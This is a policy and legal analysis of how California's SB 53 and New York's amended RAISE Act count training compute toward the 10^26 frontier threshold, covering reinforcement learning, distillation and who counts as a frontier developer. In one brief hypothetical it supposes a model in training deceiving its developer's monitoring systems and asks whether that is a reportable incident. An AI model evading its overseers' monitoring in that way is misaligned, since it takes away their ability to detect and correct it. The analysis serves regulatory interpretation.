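The legislative record does little to clarify this. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection restated the 10^26 test but left out the sentence on later training.

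### A model that reinforcement learning may push over the line

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 200 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts at programming and mathematics problems and is trained on all of them. As before, each token takes an estimated six operations per parameter in pretraining, two when the model generates an attempt and six when it is trained on one.

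| Work | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Learning from the attempts | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Writing the attempts | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 0.8 × 10^25 |

Pretraining and learning together take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold of 10^26. Including the operations used for writing brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model.

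The company could argue that writing is not training. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the model does the same kind of calculation whenever a customer asks it a question. Paragraph (i)(1) refers to the computing with which a model "was trained", which could be read to cover only the calculations that adjust the weights.

The argument for counting the computing used to write the model's attempts is stronger. The law includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, and the model cannot learn from attempts it has not made. Technical usage also supports counting it. In its method for estimating the cost of training runs, the research group Epoch AI describes reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy" (inference means running a model to produce output) and treats this inference as part of the training run. A court that interprets SB 53 liberally, as the law requires, would probably do the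 same.

Whether to count the writing matters more when developers discard many attempts, as they often do. If the company in the example keeps only one attempt in three, the model has to write 60 trillion tokens to provide 20 trillion to learn from. Writing then takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, as much as learning, and the full total rises to 1.2 × 10^26. The total without writing is still 9.6 × 10^25.

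Scoring takes computing too. If a second model of the same size reads and grades the original 20 trillion tokens, that adds another 0.8 × 10^25 operations. Grading is also computing "for" reinforcement learning, though it affects the model's own weights less directly. For programming tasks, the developer may instead run each attempt on ordinary processors to see whether the code works. Those are integer operations, so they could count, but there are too few to matter. A hundred thousand processor cores, each running 10^11 operations a second for 100 days, perform about 9 × 10^22, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

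A company cannot safely estimate these totals from how long its chips ran. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in pretraining but 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, 25 and 12.5 percent, chips perform half as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pretraining. A company that divides its chip time equally between the two would then do a third of its operations in reinforcement learning.

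### How large later training has become

Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of total training compute. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers could increase it so quickly because they started from "a very low base". If a company pretrains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses 1 percent as many for reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning hardly changes the total. Another tenfold increase makes the two stages equal and brings the total to 10^26.

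Ord doubts that such increases can continue. Using OpenAI's benchmark data, he estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to his work, calls the data on reinforcement learning "thin" and says methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. More efficient methods could let developers use less computing, or make it worthwhile to use more.

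Some of the best public figures come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own coding models, called Composer. According to Digital Applied (17 May 2026), Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold for Composer 1.5 while keeping the same pretrained model, and used more computing for post-training than for pretraining. Other labs had described the same shift only in general terms, according to the same article.

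Cursor based its next model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes more pretraining with an emphasis on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computing came from the base model (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). Cursor's *Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2.5 has the same base, but the base's share of the computing was even smaller. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports a chart that attributes 85 percent of the computing to Cursor and 7.5 percent each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.

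These figures show that later training can be several times as large as the original run, but they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because Cursor's share includes its extra pretraining. A company that starts with somebody else's finished model will also naturally do most of its own work in the later stages. Outsiders cannot recalculate the shares because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

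It is also unclear whether the percentages measure operations, chip time or money. If the 85 percent is chip time and Cursor's chips ran at half the efficiency of Moonshot's, Cursor's share of the operations would be about 74 percent.

The leading labs have published less. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came from post-training alone. This indicates how much later training improved the models, but not how many operations it used.

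*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. So a leading model's total can still be below the threshold when later training is counted. The account does not break the total down by stage or mention whether it includes generating attempts during reinforcement learning.

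OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A limit on loss alone would therefore ignore some of the training that SB 53 counts.

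### A sum compared with a second threshold

The table compares SB 53's sum with SB 1047's second threshold, which applied only when someone added at least 3 × 10^25 operations to a covered model. It assumes that every model is a foundation model and that computing costs $190 million per 10^26 operations, as before.

| Case | Operations | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company continues pretraining last year's model | 7 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 | Frontier model | Probably not covered |
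| The same, with a larger original run | 1.1 × 10^26 + 2 × 10^25 | Frontier model | Derivative |
| A company makes a coding model from an unreleased base | 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 | Frontier model | Probably covered |
| It makes a customer-service model from the same base | 8 × 10^25 + 1 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Not covered |
| An outside firm tunes an open-weight model | 9.5 × 10^25 + 1 × 10^25 | Probably a frontier model | Not covered |

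Continued pretraining is the simplest case under SB 53, because the company has to add its compute to the original run's whether it counts as fine-tuning or as another material modification. Under SB 1047, last year's model would have been below the first threshold, so the second would not have applied. The bill probably did not add the two stages together once the company had released that model.

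Continuing to pretrain existing models may be common. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses from the shape of the labs' published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do this. Neither company has confirmed it in the material he cites.

In the second row, the original model is already above the threshold, so SB 53 treats every later version as a frontier model, however small the change. SB 1047 would have treated the new version as a derivative because the company added less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

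When a company makes several products from one base model, the whole original run counts toward each product. The company cannot divide the 8 × 10^25 operations between its coding and customer-service models. But it should not have to add one product's training to the other's total, because the paragraph explains how to count the computing that trained a particular model, and the coding model's training contributed nothing to the customer-service model. A very literal reading of "any subsequent" training would count both products' training, since both started from the same preceding model, and would bring each total to 1.2 × 10^26. If the company later merged the two models' weights, the training of both would count toward the merged model, because both would have contributed to it.

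SB 1047 would probably have given the same results for these two products if the company had not released the base model, because the bill probably counted all training before a model's first release. If the base model had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, both products would be frontier models under SB 53. Under SB 1047, the coding model would have been a new covered model, because its extra training just reached the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the customer-service model would have been a derivative.

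The outside firm's case is the least certain under SB 53. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 if the original run counts no matter who did it, but 10^25 if only the firm's own work counts. The wording favors the larger total, because "the developer applies" describes the modifications and not the original run, and the preceding model can be anyone's. A firm could answer that the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and that counting another company's work would burden them. But training a frontier model does not by itself give the firm any duties, since whether it is a frontier developer also depends on how much computing it used.

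A chain of three models, such as the one that led to Composer 2.5, is harder still. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, developed it into Kimi K2.5 and published the weights, and Cursor then trained it further to make Composer 2.5. If a model had the same shares as in the chart that BestHub reports and a total of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, Moonshot's original run and Cursor's work would make up 92.5 percent of that, or about 9.7 × 10^25. The other 7.5 percent would be Moonshot's intermediate training, which is neither part of the original run nor applied by Cursor. Read literally, the paragraph does not require Cursor to count it, so the model might stay below the threshold.

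A court could avoid that result either by treating everything Moonshot did as the original training of the model that Cursor received, or by relying on the word "include" to add the missing stage. Both readings would fit paragraph (i)(1), which covers all the computing that trained the model, but the text doesn't clearly require either one.

Under SB 1047, a model like this would have fallen outside the law for a different reason. The two Kimi models together would account for only about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so the base would not have been a covered model, and the second threshold would not have applied to the 8.9 × 10^25 operations that followed. Cursor's figures show a large addition to a smaller model, which a law can cover only by adding the original and later training together. In 2024 it was natural to think of later training as a small addition to a very large model.

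### Tools and system prompts

A developer can change what a model does without further training, for example by connecting it to a web browser or writing a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). SB 1047's term "post-training modification" expressly included access to tools. SB 53 does not use that term, but someone could argue that a powerful new tool is a material modification.

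Even so, the total would hardly change, because the law counts computing operations and writing an instruction takes almost none. A developer might use a program to search for the best prompt, trying 10,000 versions on 1,000 tasks each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that takes about 4 × 10^22 operations, or 0.04% of the threshold. When the model later uses the tool for customers, that computing is not training. But if the developer trains the model to use its new browser well, those operations count like any other reinforcement learning.

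### When a changed model needs a new report

SB 53 has a separate rule for changes to a model that is already a frontier model. A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The legislature did not define "substantially modified" or tie it to a number of operations.

A developer might take a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and use another 10^24 to teach it to find weaknesses in software. The total rises by only half a percent, but the new version could be far more dangerous, and it would be hard to deny that the modification was substantial. Adding a tool or removing a safeguard might also be a substantial modification, without adding anything to the total. But a developer could use 10^25 operations to update a model's knowledge of current events and argue that the change was not substantial,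 even though all of that computing counts toward the total.

The law leaves large frontier developers much of the decision about when a modified model requires new disclosures. Each company must publish a framework describing how it determines when it has modified a model enough to require them. Companies could choose different measures, such as a rise in test scores or an amount of computing. A company must follow its own framework, so the state could hold it to the method it chose. The law does not require smaller frontier developers to explain when a change is substantial.

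A model that crosses 10^26 operations for the first time needs no such judgment. Say a company releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations in March and an updated version, trained with another 10^25, in June. The March version needs no report because it is not a frontier model. The June version's total is 1.05 × 10^26, which makes it a new frontier model, so the company has to publish a report even if users notice little difference.

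The timing differs as well. Operations count as soon as the company performs them, but the report is due only when the company makes the model available to others. Letting an outside evaluator test it does not count as deployment, nor does using it only inside the company. (Confusingly, SB 53 also refers to a "material modification" of a company's safety framework. A company that makes one must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, whether or not it has changed any model.)

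### Guidance from the two states

Neither California nor New York appears to have issued guidance on how to calculate the total. The first report on the definitions from California's Department of Technology, due by 1 January 2027, could propose clearer wording but not settle what the present wording means. On 18 November 2026, California announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York's new office could probably issue a rule explaining whether the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning count toward the total, as long as the rule stayed within the statute.

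Adding later training also makes it harder for developers to determine their status early and for outsiders to check it. The California Department of Technology must weigh both in its review. A company can plan its pretraining months ahead, but it may decide on more reinforcement learning only after seeing how well the first round worked. Outsiders can estimate pretraining from the number of parameters and tokens, where the company publishes them. For reinforcement learning, they would also need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of those the developer discarded.

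## Distilled models in the original RAISE Act

Because distillation can copy much of a large model's ability with little computing, New York's legislature included a rule for distilled models in the original RAISE Act. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own computing cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The legislature deleted the rule in March 2026. California and New York now count the operations used to train a distilled model, as they do for any other model.

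### What counted as distillation

In the text of S6953-B published by the New York State Senate, paragraph (b) of the frontier model definition covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to a teacher model that passed the act's main test of operations and cost, in paragraph (a). The act separately defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

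The act did not define supervised learning, but the term normally means training on examples that come with the right answer. Distillation fits this meaning because the student trains on the teacher's answers as if they were right. The definition covered a more thorough version too, in which the student also learns to match the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next token. That version requires closer access to the teacher.

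The act did not specify how to measure a model's size. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. A student that uses all of its 40 billion parameters on every token is much smaller than R1 by total parameters but slightly larger by parameters used per token. A student as large as its teacher was outside the definition, however closely it matched the teacher. A developer could therefore have avoided the rule by making the student a little larger than the teacher, though the student would then have cost more to run.

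"Similar or equivalent capabilities" was the vaguest condition. The act specified no tests and no percentage of the teacher's score that the student had to reach. It also left unclear whether the student had to match its teacher or the developer only had to intend it to. The first reading seems better, since a student that fails to match its teacher has little of the ability that made the teacher worth regulating.

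### How the $5 million floor moved

The bill included the $5 million figure from the start, but first used it to define a "large developer", not a frontier model. In the March 2025 print from the New York State Senate, every model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model, however little it cost. A company was a large developer, and so had duties, if it had trained at least one frontier model for more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. The Senate's text of the second print, S6953-A, kept these definitions. The figure moved into the definition of a frontier model only with S6953-B. Open States, a legislative tracker, dates that print to 9 June 2025, three days before the bill passed.

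The change mattered most to companies that were already large developers. Under the earlier prints, such a company would have needed a safety protocol even for a student it had made for $300. The change also affected which spending counted toward the $100 million total. If a company made one student for $6 million and a hundred others for $1 million each, its spending on frontier models was $106 million under the March print and $6 million under the final one.

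Even the earlier prints would not have covered a hedge fund that spent $100 million on specialized models and whose intern then distilled a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. The specialized models were not frontier models, so spending on them did not count. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the bill had thought the new floor was needed to exclude such a fund.

### What $5 million buys

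At the $2 hourly chip rent used in earlier examples, 10^18 operations cost about $1.40, so $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24. A student model could therefore qualify as a frontier model with less than 4 percent of the operations the main test requires. At the late 2026 rent of $2.74, $5 million buys about 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

The cost floor still excluded many useful students. Training the 20-billion-parameter student from the first section on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations and costs about $1.7 million. A 70-billion-parameter student trained on the same data would exceed the floor, at 4.2 × 10^24 operations and about $5.9 million.

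These figures leave out the teacher's work. If the 200-billion-parameter teacher wrote all 10 trillion tokens, the cost of the smaller student would rise to about $7.3 million. The act counted only the cost of computing in a model's final training run, so whether the teacher's work counted probably depended on when it was done. Answers the teacher had written months earlier would seem to be outside the run. But if the teacher calculated its probabilities while the student trained, that computing was arguably part of the run. The same student could therefore be covered in one case and not in the other. The cost of training the teacher did not count toward the $5 million in either case.

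It is also unclear whether the cost of the student's own pretraining counted toward the $5 million floor. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview from before the final print, the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, described the floor as $5 million spent on the distillation process. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives a similar description. But the final text refers to the compute cost "for such model", which seems to mean the whole model.

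The two readings can lead to very different results. Suppose a developer pretrains a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text at a cost of about $6.7 million, then trains it on 32 billion tokens of a frontier model's answers for about $11,000. The model is above the floor if pretraining counts, but far below it if only the distillation does.

### Five hard cases

The table assumes that each student cost more than $5 million and that the original teacher passed the main test.

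| Case | Deciding words | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| A student of a student | "as defined in paragraph (a)" | No |
| Reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader | "supervised learning technique" | Probably not |
| Web data that happens to contain a chatbot's answers | "applying knowledge distillation to" | Probably not |
| A rival's model, used through its programming interface | "the output" | Yes, if it is larger and the student matches it |
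| A student that equals its teacher only in coding | "similar or equivalent capabilities" | Probably not |

A model distilled from another distilled model was outside the rule because its immediate teacher was a frontier model only under paragraph (b). But a developer that had collected a large model's answers to train one student might reuse them to train a second, smaller one. Both students could then be covered, because the large model would be the teacher of both. Two nearly identical small models could therefore have had different statuses if one was trained on the large model's answers and the other on a student's answers.

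Researchers would not usually call a method supervised if the teacher only grades the student's attempts, because the student has no right answer to copy. On-policy distillation, a newer method, is harder to classify. The student generates its own attempt, as in reinforcement learning, but the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token. This probably counts as supervised, because the student has a target to match at each step. The original act would also have covered a student that first learned to imitate its teacher and then improved through reinforcement learning, because distillation still helped to produce it.

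Almost any large collection of recent web pages contains chatbot-written text. The definition did not require intent or set a minimum share of the data, so a literal reader could argue that training on such pages uses "the output" of a larger model. But "applying" a technique "to a frontier model" suggests a deliberate process with a particular teacher model. It would also be hard to show that a few stray answers from many different chatbots had given the new model its abilities. A developer that downloaded a published set of one frontier model's answers would have had a much weaker defense.

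Distillation through a programming interface has become the most prominent case. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation in this context means prompting one model for outputs that can train another. She cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions, which Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million interactions would supply the 32 billion tokens in the example above.

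The rule did not require access to the teacher's weights or its owner's permission, so it could apply to this kind of copying. But the copier might not have been able to tell whether it did, because it would have needed to know whether the rival's model was larger than its own and was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers of closed models often publish none of these figures.

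Bores told the podcast that the rule was for students with performance "as broad" as the teacher's, which would exclude the student that is good only at coding. The text supports this reading, since it compares the two models' capabilities as a whole. This would have left a gap, because a model needs little beyond coding to carry out a cyberattack. A court might have been reluctant to close that gap by interpretation because the original RAISE Act, unlike the two California bills, did not require courts to read it liberally.

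### How closely students match their teachers

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 contains some of the clearest public measurements of distillation. The company fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, without any reinforcement learning. It also trained one 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, which allows a comparison of the two methods.

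| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The larger student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests and did much better than the model of the same size that had no teacher. A lawyer could plausibly call the larger student's abilities "similar" to R1's, but could hardly say the same of the smaller student's. However, the tests cover only the kinds of reasoning that most of the examples taught. They do not measure whether the larger student matched R1 in factual knowledge or in managing long tasks.

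The distillation itself was very cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, training the larger student took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, which would cost about $2,000. But the student started from Qwen2.5, an already capable model that the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $4.8 million at the lower rent and $6.6 million at the higher one. The student would therefore have been near the floor if Alibaba's pretraining counted, and far below it if not. The rule would not have covered the student in either case, because R1 was itself trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

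The accounts in Anthropic's report are weaker evidence on this point. They suggest that rivals thought the answers were worth great effort, but they do not show how close the resulting models came to the original.

### For and against the rule

Bores said on the podcast that the rule was "largely in response to DeepSeek". He wanted the bill to cover companies that copied a frontier model as well as those that built one first, especially companies overseas that might introduce similar risks. When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked what the bill would lose without the rule, Bores said it would not cover cases like DeepSeek's. The R1 results support his premise that imitation can transfer ability at a small fraction of the original cost.

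The rule was not well designed for that purpose, though. Bores acknowledged that it would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, which he believed had been distilled from OpenAI's o1, because o1 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Even if the original model had met that threshold, a company that made one excellent distilled copy for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. By Bores's own arithmetic, a company that only distilled models would have reached that figure with 20 models at $5 million each.

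This weakens the argument that the rule burdened small firms. The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of open-source developers, objected to obligations on developers "because they build AI derived from frontier models". It feared that developers would restrict their open releases and that startups would lose models they relied on. That indirect effect was possible, but a startup that distilled a model for itself would almost never have had duties of its own. The coalition also repeated the common complaint that small, efficient models make computing operations a poor measure of risk, but that is a reason to have a rule for distilled models.

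The stronger objection to the distillation rule was that it was vague. Similarity would have been difficult to prove in practice, because the state would have had to choose which abilities to compare and get access to both models, and the student model's developer could have pointed to any test on which the model did badly. Labenz expected the rule to be among the most disputed parts of the bill, but opponents mostly complained in general terms. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic found some key definitions too broad or unclear and saw a "real risk to smaller companies", without singling out distillation. A joint letter from trade and policy groups, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), does not mention distillation.

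Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, doubted that the rule would apply often. He asked OpenAI's o3-pro model how many distilled models had cost more than $5 million. Its answer was probably none as of mid-2025, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It predicted that by 2029 about six companies, starting with Cohere, would join the largest American developers in making distilled models this expensive. A chatbot's guesses are weak evidence, though its prediction that most of these models would come from the companies that had trained the teacher models is easier to believe.

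### Why the rule disappeared

Governor Hochul's first proposal for rewriting the act left out the distillation rule. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* (December 2025) that Hochul wanted to replace the whole text with that of SB 53, which has no such rule. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources complained. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in, including the 72-hour reporting deadline, but failed to save the spending test for developers, which would have covered Chinese companies with low revenue. Cooley lists the distillation rule among the provisions that the March 2026 amendment removed.

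Hochul does not seem to have explained this deletion. Her signing memo criticized the original bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That criticism fits the distillation rule well, but she aimed it at the whole bill. The simplest explanation is that New York adopted California's definition and dropped the rule along with everything else that California's lacked.

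The complaint about China exaggerates the effect of deleting the rule, which would have covered a Chinese distiller only after it had spent $100 million. The deletion probably matters more for American companies' own smaller models. Under the original act, a large developer that spent $6 million distilling its main model into a cheaper version would have needed a safety protocol for that version and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

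The replacement text from the New York State Senate also drops two duties for the teacher's developer. The original act required the developer's protocol to describe tests of whether others could use the model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and expensive students counted as frontier models. It also made "unauthorized use" of a model a reportable safety incident if the use gave clear evidence of increased risk, which could have included a large distillation campaign. The replacement requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a rival can collect answers through an ordinary account without access to the weights.

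### Distilled models under the current text

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not mention distillation, so a student model counts as a frontier model only if it meets the ordinary definition. Neither law expressly adds any of the teacher's computing to the student's total.

There is a reasonable argument for counting the operations that a teacher uses to write the training data. The laws include computing "for" training, wording that seemed earlier to cover the attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Adding the teacher's 4 × 10^24 operations brings the 20-billion-parameter student to only 5.2 × 10^24, so the argument matters only for very large students. For example, a student trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations would reach 1.03 × 10^26 if the same teacher had written 20 trillion tokens for it. A developer that bought the answers from a rival might not be able to calculate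 how many operations the rival used to write them.

Counting the teacher's original training toward the student's compute is much harder to justify. One would have to argue that the teacher is a "preceding foundation model" and that distillation is a "material modification" of it. This has some support, since the teacher did come first, neither law defines "preceding", and SB 53 requires a liberal interpretation. If a court accepted the argument, every general-purpose student of a frontier model would also be a frontier model.

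That reading is weak, mainly because distillation trains the student and leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the preceding model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and R1 was only a source of examples. The reading would also produce an odd result in New York. The legislature repealed a rule that covered only students that cost over $5 million and resembled their teachers, so it is unlikely to have meant the new text to cover a $300 student that barely resembled its teacher.

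The reading is strong when the student starts as part of the teacher. Developers sometimes prune a large model, deleting some of its layers or parameters, and then use distillation to restore most of the lost ability. Nvidia has made several smaller models this way. Suppose a company prunes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations to half its size and retrains it on the original's answers with another 10^24. The smaller model's weights come from the larger one, so the larger one is the preceding foundation model, and the company has modified it. The total is 1.21 × 10^26, and the smaller model is a frontier model. If the company had started from new, random weights and used the same answers, the total would have been about 10^24, plus the operations the teacher used to generate the answers.

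Federal officials have since focused on distillation done without permission. In April 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorize sanctions for extracting American models, and the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation a day later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that the White House also accepted in the memorandum that distillation has legitimate uses, such as helping to develop open-weight models. New York's rule had applied whether or not the teacher model's owner agreed, because it addressed what the student model could do.

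## Who counts as a developer: starting a run, affiliates and $500 million in revenue

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act impose duties only on a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with a very powerful model can therefore have much lighter duties than a conglomerate with a weaker one. A company that modifies somebody else's frontier model may have no duties.

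### Starting a run

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer must have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on that model to meet the 10^26 test. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment has the same definition.

Businesses that only use a model do not meet the first condition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a company is not a frontier developer if it only licenses, hosts or builds applications on others' models. A bank that uses another company's model to answer customers therefore has no duties under either law. Neither, presumably, does a cloud company that rents out chips, since its customer decides what to train on them. Neither law settles who has "trained" a model when one company does the work for another under contract.

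The words "initiated" and "intends" can make a company a frontier developer before it has a finished model. This is slightly inconsistent with the definition of a frontier model, which refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A strict reading of that definition would exclude every unfinished model, but then "initiated" would have no effect. A court would probably accept the planned number of operations in place of the final number.

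Suppose a company plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations but abandons it at 4 × 10^25 because the results are poor. The company was a frontier developer from the start of the run. After it gives up, it has not used enough computing power and no longer intends to, so the present tense of "intends" suggests that it stops being one. The state could argue that the company still counts because it "has initiated" such a run, which nothing can undo. The present-tense reading seems better, because California's legislators wanted to spare companies behind the frontier, and a company that failed to train a frontier model is one of them. If the company keeps a saved copy and plans to resume next year, it remains a frontier developer because it still intends to finish the run.

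The company's status during those weeks has few consequences in California, because it must publish a transparency report only when it releases the model. The status matters most for employees, because SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer and cover all of its foundation models. The company therefore could not punish a member of its safety staff for reporting a serious danger during the run.

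A company can also become a frontier developer by expanding a run already under way. If it starts a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and decides, after 6 × 10^25, to continue to 1.3 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, before the count reaches 10^26. Planned reinforcement learning counts too, so a company that intends to pretrain with 8 × 10^25 operations and add 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning later is a frontier developer from the first day. A company that passes the threshold without planning to becomes one when the total exceeds 10^26.

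Intent is harder to judge when a plan is conditional. For example, managers may approve 9 × 10^25 operations and agree to double the run if the early results are good. Neither law defines "intends", and outsiders would need budgets, chip reservations or internal messages to learn what the company intended. A company could keep its official plan just below the threshold and extend the run late, but it would still count as a developer once the run crossed the threshold, because "has used" applies regardless of the plan.

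It is also unclear whether a developer must report an incident involving an unfinished model. A model that has received 8 × 10^25 of a planned 1.5 × 10^26 training operations might deceive its developer's monitoring systems in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. That would be a critical safety incident if the model were a frontier model. The developer could argue that the model has not reached 10^26 operations. The state could answer that the definition of a frontier developer already treats a model in training as a frontier model. California could add that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally.

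A company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer permanently, because "has trained" has no time limit. If it trained one in 2026 and only small models afterwards, it would still be a frontier developer in 2035. It would have little to report, but California's whistleblower rules would still protect its safety staff.

### One model, two companies

Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and an outside firm fine-tunes it with another 10^25, at a cost of about $19 million. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the fine-tuned model is probably a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so it is uncertain whether the model has a frontier developer.

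On a narrow reading, the model has no frontier developer. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, and the outside firm used only a tenth of it. The original company's model never reached the threshold. If training a frontier model were enough to make the firm a frontier developer, the legislature would not have needed to mention how much computing power the person had used.

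Under the broad reading, the outside firm is a frontier developer. Its computing must meet "the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, which include the rule that the original run counts toward the total. The firm arguably used the computing that went into the first company's weights by building on them. The clause about computing would still have a purpose, because it would establish when an unfinished run counts.

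The table applies both readings to four pairs of companies.

| Original company's operations | Outside firm's operations | Original company a frontier developer? | Outside firm, narrow reading | Outside firm, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |

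The second row shows the best argument for the narrow reading. Under the broad reading, a hobbyist who spent about $190 fine-tuning a large open model would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the result. A court could avoid this by ignoring fine-tuning that was not "material", but it would have to decide how much was material because the text gives no figure.

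The third row shows that the narrow reading leaves some frontier models without a responsible developer. The outside firm does most of the work, in roughly the proportions that BestHub reported for Composer 2.5, and produces a model above the threshold, yet nobody has to publish a report or tell the state about an incident. The narrow reading still fits the words "the person has used" better, and it agrees with the California legislators' wish to spare smaller companies.

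New York's definition of a "person" closes part of this gap because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies agreed that one would stop training at 9.5 × 10^25 and the other would finish, the group would have used 1.05 × 10^26 and could be a frontier developer. Publishing weights for anyone to download would hardly count as acting in concert with everyone who fine-tunes them. SB 53 doesn't define "person", so a California company that divided a run between two subsidiaries could argue that each was a separate person below the threshold. SB 53 includes affiliates when it measures revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention them. A court would probably reject this evasion, perhaps by treating the parent company as the person that trained the model.

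When the original open model is a frontier model, its developer has duties when releasing it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define "deploy" to include making a model available for "modification", so a large developer's risk assessments should reasonably consider what others could do by fine-tuning it. Neither law expressly requires tests of modified versions, as SB 1047 did, or bars the release of a model that fails such tests.

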